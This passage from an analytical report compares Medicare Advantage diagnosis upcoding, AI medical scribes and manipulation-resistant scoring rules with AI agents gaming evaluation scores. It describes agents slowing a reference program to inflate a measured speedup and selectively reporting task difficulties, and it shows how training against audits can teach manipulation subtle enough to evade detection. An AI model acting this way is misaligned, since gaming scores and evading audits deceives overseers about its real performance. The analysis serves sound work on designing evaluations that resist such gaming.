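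Zapzalka and colleagues' method could help where an agent labels the difficulty of its own tasks. A hard task should also be harder for other models. Suppose other models succeed 40 percentage points less often on tasks known to be hard than on easy ones, but only 28 points less often on tasks the agent labels hard. If the agent labels every truly hard task as hard, the method estimates that 30 percent of its "hard" labels are false. This estimate would be too high if some tasks are hard for the agent but not for other models, because honest labels would be counted as false.

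Audits that check whether a covariate was recorded accurately can miss some manipulation. For example, an agent can truncate its answers, which changes their length even though the length is still recorded correctly. Checks of medical records similarly miss diagnoses that are true but were entered for payment. The evaluator therefore also has to ask whether the agent changed the covariate to improve its score.

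### Penalties for AI agents and training on audit results

A developer can penalise a model by reducing its reward in training or by not deploying it. In training, a penalty deters manipulation if it makes the average reward for manipulating lower than the reward for honesty. Suppose the reward is the measured speedup, and an honest program earns 1.25 but the agent can raise this to 2.0 by slowing the reference program. If the evaluator audits some submissions and only corrects their scores, manipulation earns more on average at any audit rate below 100 percent. If manipulated submissions score zero when audited, manipulation earns an average of 2 × (1 − p) at audit rate p, so honesty earns more once p exceeds 37.5 percent. If they score −5, an audit rate of 11 percent is enough.

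A penalty applied after training, such as exclusion from a leaderboard, does not change how a model behaves unless someone retrains it. The penalty does give the developer a reason to train the next model differently.

Using the audit's verdict in training carries another risk, because training rewards whatever lowers the chance of detection. Suppose the model sometimes slows the reference crudely for a speedup of 2.0 and sometimes does it subtly for 1.8. The audit catches the crude version half the time and the subtle version one time in ten, and gives a caught submission zero. The average rewards are:

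- **Honest program:** 1.25
- **Crude manipulation:** 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0
- **Subtle manipulation:** 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62

Training would make the subtle version more common. The share of manipulated submissions that the audit catches would fall from 50 towards 10 percent, and a developer who looked only at the number caught might think the problem was nearly solved. Insurers have a similar incentive to move false diagnoses out of the groups that OIG targets, but a training algorithm can try thousands of variations and get an audit result for each.

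Training against an audit is less likely to teach a model to evade it if the audit measures the covariate accurately every time, because even subtle manipulation is then detected. Otherwise, a developer can keep a second audit, based on a different kind of check, out of training. The developer should also avoid repeatedly using the second audit to choose between models, because this also favours models that happen to escape it, although more slowly than training does. If manipulation becomes rarer in the audit used for training but not in the one held back, the model has learned to avoid detection.

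## How coding and countermeasures have escalated

Audits can't stop insurers from recording true diagnoses for payment, so CMS has also changed which diagnoses raise a payment and which records insurers may take them from. Insurers have adapted to these changes. More recently, hospitals that use AI to write medical notes have begun a similar contest with the insurers that pay their bills.

### Home assessments and chart reviews

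An insurer earns about $3,400 a year on average for reporting one of the 20 most common conditions in private plans, according to MedPAC, so it can afford to search for diagnoses. Medicare counts a diagnosis only if it comes from a face-to-face visit with a qualified clinician, but the insurer may arrange that visit itself. In a health risk assessment, often at the member's home, a clinician asks about the member's health and records any conditions. These conditions can raise the insurer's payment even if nobody treats them afterwards.

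In a chart review, the insurer or a contractor reads notes from earlier visits to look for conditions the doctor left off the bill. The insurer then submits a chart-review record with the extra diagnoses. It can link this record to a particular visit or leave it unlinked. CMS can't tell whether an unlinked diagnosis came from an eligible visit, so it relies on the insurer's word.

*The Game(ing) isn't Over*, by Correa and Patil, reports that most insurers had invested heavily in finding diagnoses by the early 2010s. The foundation Arnold Ventures (2026) cites a MedPAC finding that assessments and chart reviews together account for about half of private plans' coding intensity. MedPAC recommended in 2016 that CMS stop counting diagnoses from assessments, but CMS still counts them.

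### The formula change of 2014 to 2016

Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in a formula that left out some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. MedPAC estimates that this lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points, but the reduction didn't last. In a letter to CMS, MedPAC (2026) estimates that coding intensity, before applying the flat correction, was 10 percent in 2015 and 8 percent in 2016 and 2017. It returned to 10 percent in 2018 and reached 17 percent in 2022.

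Insurers may not have needed new methods to reverse the reduction. A study that MedPAC cites found that private plans' risk scores grew about 1 percent a year faster than traditional Medicare's between 2008 and 2015. At that rate, growth would cancel a 2.5-point cut in two and a half years. Later growth was faster, at almost 2 points a year between 2017 and 2022.

### The V28 formula

CMS phased in a formula called Version 28 (V28), which determined a third of each risk score in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and the whole score in 2026.

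V28 gives no weight to some diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. One is angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. In the 20% of contracts with the highest coding intensity, angina was recorded 2.5 times as often as in traditional Medicare.

Other diagnoses still count, but their severity no longer matters. Compared with traditional Medicare, private plans had reported uncomplicated diabetes less often and diabetes with complications far more often. V28 gives its three diabetes categories the same weight, so an insurer gains nothing by moving a patient into a more severe category, though it still gains by reporting diabetes at all. A plan whose patients really have more complications also loses the extra payment for them.

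Johnson (2026), in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, applied both V28 and the formula it replaced to the same 2023 diagnoses. Private plans' scores were 18 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare under the old formula and 9 percent higher under V28, a difference of 8.8 percentage points before rounding. MedPAC also cites an estimate by Kronick and colleagues that V28 would have lowered coding intensity by about 7.3 points in 2021, so the evidence for an effect of roughly this size comes from more than one year.

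V28 had its largest effect on the insurers that coded most, unlike the flat correction. Coding intensity fell by an average of 11.5 points at organisations that had been at 20 to 25 percent under the old formula, and by 5 points at those that had been at 5 to 10 percent.

Insurers are still paid for much of the extra coding. Johnson examined the ten conditions that had contributed most to the difference in recording between private plans and traditional Medicare, and found that the codes V28 excludes accounted for 30 percent of that difference. The other 70 percent came mainly from diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Just 29 codes that still count account for 52 percent of the total, so an insurer that wants to recover lost revenue can focus on a small number of codes.

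### How insurers adapted to V28

The 8.8-point reduction is V28's effect on diagnoses that clinicians recorded mostly under the old incentives, when the old formula still determined two-thirds of the resulting payments. To project 2026, MedPAC subtracts V28's effect and adds 0.7 points a year for ordinary growth, the rate it observed between 2023 and 2024. It doesn't separately account for insurers learning to code for V28, and the risk scores that would show whether they have learned to do so aren't available yet.

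So far, the evidence that insurers are changing how they code is indirect. Correa and Patil report that companies have begun to sell training programmes, coding manuals and AI software for V28. This shows that insurers want to adapt, but it doesn't show how much the products raise risk scores.

There is better evidence that insurers adapted financially. Each insurer bids the amount it will accept to provide the standard benefits. If the bid is below Medicare's benchmark, the insurer receives part of the difference as a rebate, most of which it spends on extra benefits. Insurers adjusted their bids as V28 came in, and MedPAC found that rebates reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026. Arnold Ventures cites evidence that insurers absorbed more than three-quarters of V28's effect on their revenue and left benefits and premiums largely unchanged. Insurers had warned that lower payments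 would harm members, but under V28 this mostly hasn't happened.

### The 2027 rule on unlinked chart reviews

In January 2026, CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews in 2027. Unlinked reviews made up about 42 percent of all chart-review records in 2023, according to MedPAC. CMS also proposed to recalculate the formula's weights from newer data.

The final policy, in CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), was weaker. CMS kept the old weights to give insurers more time to adjust to V28. It excluded unlinked chart reviews but made an exception for people who switch between private insurers, because the new insurer may be unable to link a diagnosis to the old insurer's visit records.

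CMS expects the exclusion to lower payments by 1.53 percent. It gave the same figure for the proposal, but the two aren't comparable because the proposal used the new weights. Under the weights CMS kept, excluding all unlinked records would have lowered payments by 1.78 percent, so the exception reduces the cut by 0.25 percentage points.

Matthew Fiedler, an economist at Brookings (2026), doubts that the rule will remove this much, because insurers can recover the diagnoses in other ways. They may be able to link the chart reviews to visits, since fewer than 0.1 percent of members have an unlinked chart review but no recorded visit that year. Some insurers already link nearly all their chart reviews. If an insurer can't link a review, it can encourage a clinician to record the condition at a later visit, such as a home assessment.

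MedPAC and CMS both tried to match the unlinked records from 2023 to visits and got almost opposite results. MedPAC found a visit by the same patient on the same dates for 80 percent of the records, and expects most of those to remain in use as linked records. CMS's *2027 announcement* reports that about 85 percent of 88.8 million records matched no visit. CMS allowed the dates to differ by up to three days but also required the billing provider to match. That requirement probably explains most of the disagreement. A match on patient and date alone could pair a diagnosis from one doctor's notes with a visit to another doctor.

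The two results imply very different savings. If every record affects payment equally, the reduction shrinks from 1.53 percent to about 0.3 percent when insurers recover 80 percent of the records, and to about 1.3 percent when they recover 15 percent.

CMS's matching result doesn't refute Fiedler, however. CMS believes that insurers should have reported most of the unmatched records as visits or can link them to existing ones. If so, an insurer can keep the diagnosis by submitting the missing visit record, and it has until at least 31 January 2028 to do this for 2027 payments. When commenters raised this possibility, CMS replied that the rule was meant to make the data more reliable and had no target for risk scores. Linking a diagnosis to a visit does make the data more reliable, because an auditor can check the diagnosis more easily, but it doesn't reduce the payment.

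Ordinary growth in risk scores will also offset the rule. The 2.4-point fall in the coding gap that Fiedler calculated for 2027 was based on CMS's January proposals. The same sum for the final policies is:

change in coding gap = 2.50 − 1.12 − 1.53 = −0.15 points

The 2.50 is the expected growth in private plans' risk scores, the 1.12 adjusts for growth in traditional Medicare's scores, and the 1.53 reflects the chart-review rule. The gap would hardly change if insurers recovered only as much as CMS expects, but it would widen by about 1.4 points if they recovered every excluded diagnosis.

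Insurers also spend money recovering diagnoses, and Fiedler expects them to pass on some of that cost through higher bids. If they recover enough diagnoses, the rule could do more harm than good. He notes that a larger flat correction could reduce payments without this cost, although it would also penalise insurers that code lightly.

### AI tools that write medical notes

An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Hospitals adopted these tools largely to reduce paperwork and burnout, but a fuller note can also raise payments. Insurers outside Medicare Advantage usually pay doctors by the visit and pay more for complex visits, so the recorded complexity is a covariate that scales the fee.

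In Medicare Advantage, a fuller note mainly benefits the insurer, because the government pays it more for patients with more recorded diagnoses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that the doctor gains only if the contract with the insurer shares this revenue. The same software can therefore raise both an insurer's income from Medicare and the bills it receives from doctors.

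The most quoted figures come from two health-care providers. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores rose by 14 percent, and doctors billed 11 percent more work units. Dai and colleagues took these figures from a web page by Abridge, the company that makes the scribe. At Texas Oncology, recorded diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1, according to a one-page report by Doshi and colleagues in *JCO Oncology Practice* in 2024.

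Both increases are large, but Dai and colleagues describe no comparison group for either, so other changes at the same time may explain part of them. Abridge also had a commercial reason to publish a favourable result. Neither figure shows whether the added diagnoses were correct.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced that they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits that doctors billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by about 12 to 20 points for new patients. In one system, doctors were billing 80 percent of new patients' visits at these levels by 2024.

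This design can't show how much of the rise the scribes caused. All six systems had adopted them, and most adoption came near the end of the period. New billing rules in 2021 also made the level of a visit depend on medical decision-making or total time, with less emphasis on the patient's history and physical examination. An earlier analysis by Trilliant Health found that the share of doctors' office visits billed at the second-highest level for established patients also rose nationally, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023.

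The best study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. It compared changes in adopters' billing with changes among the other doctors, and found no sign that the groups were diverging beforehand. Adopters billed an extra 1.81 relative value units (the units Medicare uses to set doctors' fees) a week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor.

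Most of that increase probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week but billed only 0.04 more units per visit. At 0.04 units per visit, a doctor would need about 45 visits a week to produce the whole 1.81, and the sample averages roughly ten. Holmgren and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining increase reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding. Doctors chose whether to adopt a scribe, and the results come from one organisation. Still, the study suggests the effect on billing per visit can be much smaller than the Riverside and Trilliant figures imply.

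### Insurers' automatic reductions

In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Dai and colleagues cite Cigna's policy notice and report that Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews.

Insurers regard AI-assisted billing as a serious cost. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) cites a survey of actuaries at 27 health plans, conducted by the consultancy PwC. Nearly 70 percent placed AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers. But PwC ranked cost drivers by how far they departed from past trends, and labour, supplies and the amount of care patients use still contribute more to the increase in costs.

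The American Hospital Association argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that higher billing reflects sicker patients, new coding rules and more accurate records. It objects that insurers often reduce claims without reading the medical record and reverse many of the reductions on appeal. It also points out that some of the same insurers describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it.

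The case for more accurate records is plausible. Dai and colleagues note that busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complex a decision was. A scribe can capture both from the conversation. The hospitals' evidence that patients are sicker is weaker. The AHA cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are. But the index depends on hospitals' own records of diagnoses and procedures, so fuller recording would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

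Automatic reductions don't distinguish well between accurate and inflated claims. Trilliant Health puts the payment difference between neighbouring billing levels at roughly $10 to $40. If an appeal costs $50 in staff time, a doctor loses money by appealing even when the original claim was right. Doctors who billed accurately then lose as much per reduced claim as those who didn't. Medicare's flat correction similarly disadvantages light coders.

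Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in the share of claims that insurers denied, but their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began. Even with later data, a partial reduction in payment might not have counted as a denial.

### Did anyone optimise the tools for payment?

None of these studies shows that a developer trained a scribe to increase payment. The closest evidence is marketing. In July 2025, the scribe company Ambience Healthcare advertised that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance", and PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) found that many scribes were expanding into coding with the promise of optimising the level of each visit. A company can make that promise even if its software only records everything, because complete records often bring higher payment.

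Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because producing the same shift everywhere would take a conspiracy among software companies or doctors at unrelated health systems. That argument doesn't rule out optimisation. If several companies each adjusted their software to please customers who wanted more revenue, billing would rise in all six systems without coordination.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by comparing diagnoses that raise payment with diagnoses that don't. Software that only makes complete records easier to produce should add both kinds, while software optimised for payment should add mainly the first kind, and its output should change when the formula does. For example, if a scribe recorded angina less often in patients with the same symptoms after V28 stopped paying for it, the payment formula would be the likely reason. The Texas Oncology figure covers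 diagnoses in general and the Riverside figure covers only those that count towards risk scores, so neither can be used for this comparison.

Fuller reporting and manipulation by AI agents need different remedies. Suppose an evaluator corrects an agent's score for the difficulties the agent reports in a task. An agent that reports every difficulty it meets may write longer reports than earlier agents did, but the reports will stop growing once they are complete, and the evaluator can recalculate the weight given to each difficulty to match. An agent trained to raise its adjusted score may instead learn to report whichever difficulties earn the largest correction. When the evaluator changes the weights, further training will teach it to report different ones. An evaluator who sees only that reported difficulty has risen can't tell which kind of agent it has.

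### How the two sequences compare with the models

As in the models, the Medicare sequence began when a payer published a rule and agents responded. In the contest over AI notes, hospitals moved first because a new technology made detailed records cheaper. Insurers then changed the rule for paying claims.

In the basic model, an agent shifts a covariate by t ÷ h, where t is the covariate's weight in the score and h sets how steeply the cost of manipulation rises. V28 reduces t to zero for the diagnoses it excludes, removing the payment incentive to add them. The chart-review rule leaves t unchanged but raises h, because insurers now have to find or create a visit record. AI tools lower h. Inflation in the score is t² ÷ h, so if software halved h, inflation would double, and the payer would have to cut t by about 29 percent to return it to its earlier level. That cut would also underpay for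 real illness.

In both sequences, the payer bears most of the cost and passes it on. MedPAC estimates that all the extra payments to private plans, including those from selection, will raise premiums for Medicare's medical insurance by about $11 billion in 2026, or roughly $175 per person. People in traditional Medicare pay this too, without receiving the plans' extra benefits. In employer insurance, higher bills raise premiums until insurers cut the rates they pay. Dai and colleagues warn that practices that adopt AI late could then face the lower rates without having had the earlier gains. These practices would lose in the same way as the honest agent in the signal-jamming model. Small practices and clinics for poor patients are most at risk because they have less money and fewer staff to set up the tools.

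Neither escalation has ended. MedPAC projects a fall in coding intensity, but intensity also fell after the formula change of 2014 to 2016, then rose above its old level within about three years. The chart-review rule takes effect in January 2027, and insurers can submit data for that year's payments into 2028, so its effect won't be clear before 2028. In the contest over AI notes, researchers haven't yet measured how much the automatic reductions save or how doctors have changed their notes in response.

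## Adjustment rules designed to resist manipulation

An evaluator who expects manipulation can lose less accuracy to it by dropping a covariate, giving it less weight, replacing it with a proxy that is harder to manipulate, deducting a flat amount from every score, or measuring the covariate independently. Medicare already combines two of these remedies by dropping some diagnoses in V28 and applying a flat 5.9 percent deduction. The best choice depends mostly on how well the evaluator knows how difficult manipulation is for the agents.

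### Flat corrections when costs are known

Kaur and colleagues judge a rule by its average squared error after agents have responded to it. Take a single covariate whose true values have a variance of 1 and whose correct weight is 1. The error beyond what no rule could avoid is then:

excess error = (1 − t)² + (t² ÷ h − d)²

As before, t is the covariate's weight, h sets how steeply the difficulty of manipulation rises, and t² ÷ h is the score inflation. The flat deduction is d. The first term is the loss from correcting too little, and the second is the square of the inflation left after the deduction.

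If h is 2, the evaluator can keep the full weight, deduct 0.5 and have no excess error. Kaur and colleagues prove that no linear rule does better when all agents have the same costs and the evaluator knows them. The agents still waste effort on manipulation, but this measure of error does not include that waste.

The argument that the other remedies improve accuracy therefore assumes that the difficulty of manipulation is uncertain or differs between agents. Even so, Kaur and colleagues' main results are about an evaluator who doesn't deduct anything for manipulation, because an ordinary regression on unmanipulated data doesn't produce such a deduction.

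### Which covariates to keep

Kaur and colleagues let this evaluator choose which covariates to keep and adjust a single setting for ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all the weights together. They argue that agencies can seldom rebuild a payment formula from scratch, but can adjust an existing one in these ways.

Let S be the set of covariates the evaluator keeps. The bound compares the error under the best ridge setting with the lowest error that any weights could achieve without a deduction:

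extra error ≤ predictive loss − manipulability gain + heterogeneity gap

extra error ≤ L(S) − [Γ(all) − Γ(S)] + C(S) × δ(S)²

L(S) is the information in the dropped covariates that the kept ones can't reproduce. If the evaluator drops a covariate with weight 1 and keeps another that has correlation r with it but adds no information of its own, the loss is 1 − r².

Γ(S) is the least damage from manipulation possible when the evaluator uses only the covariates in S. The damage is the accuracy lost by moving the weights away from their best statistical fit, plus the square of the remaining inflation. Dropping a manipulable covariate usually lowers Γ, and the reduction is called the manipulability gain.

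The last term reflects using one ridge setting for every covariate. δ(S) measures how much the kept covariates differ in how easy they are to manipulate, and C(S) is a multiplier that grows with their manipulability and predictive value.

Suppose covariates A and B are uncorrelated and each has a correct weight of 1. In one case A is easy to manipulate, with an h of 0.1, and B is hard, with an h of 10. In the other case both have an h of 0.1. Without a deduction, the lowest excess errors are:

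| Rule | A easy, B hard | Both easy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both and shrink them equally | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Drop A and shrink B | 1.01 | 1.77 |
| Set each weight separately | 0.82 | 1.63 |

When only A is easy to manipulate, equal shrinkage must cut both weights to about 0.2, which discards most of the information in B. Dropping A is better. It has a predictive loss of 1, a manipulability gain of 0.81 and no heterogeneity gap, so its error is 0.19 above the minimum of 0.82. Keeping both covariates avoids the predictive loss but leaves the error 0.62 above the minimum. When both are easy to manipulate, the same ridge setting works equally well for each, so the evaluator should keep both.

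Manipulability alone is therefore a poor reason to drop a covariate. In this model, an evaluator who can set every weight separately never needs to drop one. Even a very small weight recovers some information, and the inflation it causes grows only with the square of the weight. In the first case, the best separate weights are about 0.14 for A and 0.94 for B. Dropping a covariate helps only because a shared ridge setting can't give A and B such different weights.

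The bound is much better at identifying what matters than at predicting the size of an error. With A easy and B hard, the formula's upper limit on the heterogeneity gap is about 94 million, but the actual gap is 0.62. An evaluator choosing between rules should calculate each rule's error directly, as Kaur and colleagues' search procedure does.

They also suggest using audits and reporting requirements to even out how hard the kept covariates are to manipulate. In the example, an audit that made A harder to manipulate would let the evaluator keep A without shrinking B so heavily.

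### A simulated Medicare payment formula

Kaur and colleagues tested their approach on 5,000 simulated patients. The patients' conditions came from a model of a national survey in which people report their own illnesses, so insurers did not influence the starting data. Thirty of V28's 115 diagnosis groups occurred among these patients. The researchers used published estimates of how much more often private plans record each diagnosis to set how easy it was to manipulate, and they generated outcomes from V28's published weights.

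Keeping 25 of the 30 groups and shrinking their weights reduced the error after manipulation by about 40 percent, compared with only shrinking the weights of all 30. Keeping 20 groups gave the lowest error, but keeping 25 did almost as well. The 25-group rule also did better than rules that chose groups only by predictive value or only by manipulability, and better than dropping groups without shrinking the remaining weights.

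One alternative was a real proposal to exclude the ten diagnosis groups that contribute most to private plans' higher coding. Six of the ten occurred in the simulated data. The 25-group rule kept all six and had lower error than the rule that excluded them.

None of the rules in the comparison included a flat deduction for manipulation, so the 40 percent figure is not an estimate of what Medicare would gain. The simulated insurers raised every patient's score by the same amount, so a correctly set deduction would have removed all the error from manipulation. Real insurers add a diagnosis to only some patients, which a flat deduction can't undo. Kaur and colleagues analyse costs that vary between patients and put a limit on how much this variation can change a rule's error, but they don't include the variation in the simulation.

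### Uncertain manipulation costs

Two examples from Kaur and colleagues show why an evaluator who is unsure of the costs might prefer shrinkage to a flat deduction. In the first, the only covariate has a correct weight of 1, and the evaluator knows only that h is between 0.4 and 2. At full weight, the score inflation is therefore between 0.5 and 2.5.

An evaluator relying on a flat deduction would choose the midpoint, 1.5. The deduction could be wrong by up to 1 in either direction, so the worst-case excess error is 1. If the evaluator makes no deduction but halves the weight, inflation falls to a quarter of its earlier level and can't exceed 0.625:

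worst-case error = (1 − 0.5)² + 0.625² = 41/64 ≈ 0.64

Shrinkage does better here because the comparison is based on the worst case. If inflation at full weight is 1.5, the flat deduction has no excess error, while the halved weight has an error of 0.39. The flat deduction is more accurate whenever inflation at full weight is between about 0.95 and 2.25, which is nearly two-thirds of the range.

An evaluator can also combine the two. With a weight of 0.59 and a deduction of 0.52, which is the midpoint of the possible inflation at that weight, the worst-case error falls to 0.29. Kaur and colleagues leave the design of combined rules to future work, but this result follows from their formula.

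The second example adds a proxy, a covariate that carries no extra information but has a correlation of 0.98 with the first one. The proxy's h is known to be 2, while the first covariate's is again between 0.4 and 2. The worst-case errors are:

| Rule | Worst-case excess error |
|---|---|
| Flat deduction, original covariate at full weight | 1 |
| Drop the original covariate, no shrinkage | 0.270 |
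| Keep both covariates and shrink | 0.240 |
| Drop the original covariate and shrink the proxy | 0.172 |

The last rule gives the proxy a weight of 0.784. The imperfect correlation and the shrinkage together add 0.078 to the loss, and inflation adds another 0.094. Uncertainty about the original covariate no longer matters because nobody gains by manipulating it.

A flat deduction works well again once the uncertain covariate is removed. If the evaluator gives the proxy its best statistical weight of 0.98 and deducts the known inflation of 0.48, the only remaining error is the predictive loss, 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. This is less than a quarter of the error with shrinkage, but the evaluator must know the proxy's manipulation cost exactly.

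### Risk scores based on patient surveys

Insurers don't write patients' survey answers about their own health, so those answers could serve as a proxy for diagnoses. Kaur and colleagues cite two 2025 proposals to use such surveys in Medicare payments, by Bellerose and colleagues and by McWilliams and colleagues. Bellerose and colleagues found that combining survey answers with diagnosis codes made risk adjustment more accurate.

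Combining diagnoses with survey answers in one score can also weaken the incentive to add diagnoses. Suppose a patient's true health has a variance of 1, and that diagnoses and survey answers each measure it with an independent error whose variance is 0.25. If the score uses only diagnoses, their best weight is 0.8, and 20 percent of the variation in health remains unexplained. Adding survey answers gives each measure a weight of 0.44 and reduces the unexplained share to 11 percent. Inflation is proportional to the square of the weight, so the inflation from diagnoses falls by 69 percent if manipulation costs stay the same.

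Replacing diagnoses with survey answers would remove the incentive to add diagnoses, but it would also lose any information that only the diagnoses contain. A survey score that adds nothing new loses 19 percent of the variation that the diagnoses captured if its correlation with the diagnosis score is 0.9, and 51 percent if the correlation is 0.7. In the example of uncertain costs, the best mixture of shrinkage and deduction had a worst-case error of 0.29, so a proxy that nobody could manipulate would need a correlation of at least 0.84 to do better.

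Survey answers can change too when money depends on them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Medicare patients have less reason to misreport because the extra payment goes to the insurer. But the insurer could encourage its sickest members to respond, or remind members of their illnesses shortly before the survey.

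### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the best test of a manipulation-resistant rule on real people. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide how much credit to offer. The researchers couldn't make loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

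In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which gave the researchers data on normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for changing one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to a payment as the number of people called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of manipulation ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

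The researchers then built two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rule used LASSO, a method that shrinks weights and drops weak predictors but assumes behaviour won't change. For the resistant rule, they chose weights that would predict well after people had responded to the rule. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The resistant rule kept most of the weight on calls, reduced the deduction for texts sent to 0.11, and used evening texts in place of texts received.

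Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a given characteristic, such as a high income. Some saw only the target, while others also saw the weights and a calculator that converted behaviour into earnings. The error is the typical gap between what the rule paid and what it should have paid given the person's real characteristic:

| Situation, average over all characteristics | Standard rule | Resistant rule |
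|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, weights secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, weights disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The resistant rule was about 2 percent less accurate than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to manipulate. When participants knew the weights, its error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, and the difference was statistically significant. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent, while replacing the secret standard rule with a disclosed resistant one raised the error by only 9.3 percent. For income alone, the resistant rule's advantage of 19 cents could easily be due to chance.

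Much of the improvement came from allowing for differences in people's ability to manipulate. This supports Frankel and Kartik's argument for underweighting. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a rule that excluded the most manipulable behaviours. It removed useful information and did worse than the resistant rule, which is consistent with Kaur and colleagues' conclusion.

But the experiment was a fairly mild test. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence, so even an unmanipulated rule predicted poorly. Participants also had a week to respond to each rule, whereas an AI agent in training may get thousands of attempts. The researchers' model predicted an error of $4.02 for the resistant rule, which was close to the actual error, and $7.78 for the standard rule, which was much too high. The model was therefore more useful for choosing between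 rules than for forecasting how much damage manipulation would do.

### When the costs or the clean data are wrong

The resistant rule needs an estimate of manipulation costs, and experiments that pay people to manipulate are expensive. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including experts and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. Their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs.

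Even poor guesses of the costs could be useful. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compares the predicted errors of the disclosed rules. For income, the error was $3.88 with the standard rule, $3.64 with a rule based on guessed costs and $3.59 with one based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

The evaluator also needs to model correctly how the cost of changing behaviour rises with the size of the change. If the cost rises with the square of the change, doubling the payment should double the change. According to the appendix, this was roughly true in Kenya, although people responded less to deductions than to rewards.

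Using a wrong estimate of manipulation costs can still be much better than ignoring them. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the resistant rule had an average squared error of 1.9 when the evaluator knew the costs. The error rose to 10.8 when the evaluator thought manipulation was twice as costly as it was and ignored how changing one behaviour affected the cost of changing another. An ordinary regression, which ignores manipulation costs entirely, had an error of 3,961. The researchers chose the simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail, so a gap this large isn't typical.

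Data from before any manipulation matter because retraining on manipulated data can fail repeatedly. In a similar simulation in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, an ordinary regression gave the most manipulable behaviour a weight of about 3. After people responded, a new regression gave it a weight near zero. People then manipulated something else instead, and the next regression restored the weight of 3. Each of the first four rules had an error below 2 on its own training data, but an error of about 1,500 or 4,200 once people had responded to it. The process still hadn't settled after a thousand rounds, when two successive rules had errors of about 8,400 and 1,100.

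An evaluator without clean data can sometimes estimate them by varying the rule at random. Suppose agents facing a weight of 1 report an average covariate of 3, and otherwise similar agents facing a weight of 2 report 4. If the response is proportional to the weight, each unit of weight adds 1 to the report, so the true average is 2. Björkegren and colleagues describe a method of this kind but warn that the result depends more on the model being correct than it would with clean data. Medicare could use the method only if it randomly assigned insurers to different payment weights.

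A developer can test how manipulation responds to a covariate's weight more easily with AI agents, for example by training copies of one model on rewards that give the covariate different weights. If doubling the weight doubles the average slowdown of the reference program, shrinking the weight should work roughly as the theoretical model predicts. If every copy slows the reference program as much as it can, shrinking the weight modestly won't help. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new AI model.

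### Keeping covariates out of an AI agent's reach

These estimates are unnecessary if the agent can't influence the covariate. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find which variables an agent may have an incentive to control by drawing a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it affects. In a speedup test on a shared machine, one arrow runs from the agent's code to the reference time and another from the reference time to the score, so the agent can gain by slowing the reference.

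The evaluator can prevent the agent from affecting the measured reference time by timing the reference before the agent starts, or on a machine that the agent can't reach. The agent then has no incentive to slow its local copy of the reference, even if it can, and the evaluator can still fully adjust scores for the reference time. Difficulty estimates from a frozen set of other models work the same way, as long as the agent's developer didn't influence those models' results.

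A reference time measured in advance, on another machine or a week earlier, may not reflect the conditions under which the agent's program ran. If the agent's machine takes 10 percent longer than the evaluator's to run the same program, a true speedup of 1.25 is measured as about 1.14. The evaluator can avoid this by running the reference program and the agent's program one after the other on the same clean machine, resetting it in between.

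Some covariates can't be fixed in advance because the agent creates them as part of its work, as with the length of an answer. For such cases, an evaluator could change the objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training an agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through parts of the world it shouldn't use as a means to a reward. For an adjusted score, the change would be:

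ordinary objective: score(outcome under action a, covariate under action a)

path-specific objective: score(outcome under action a, covariate under reference action a₀)

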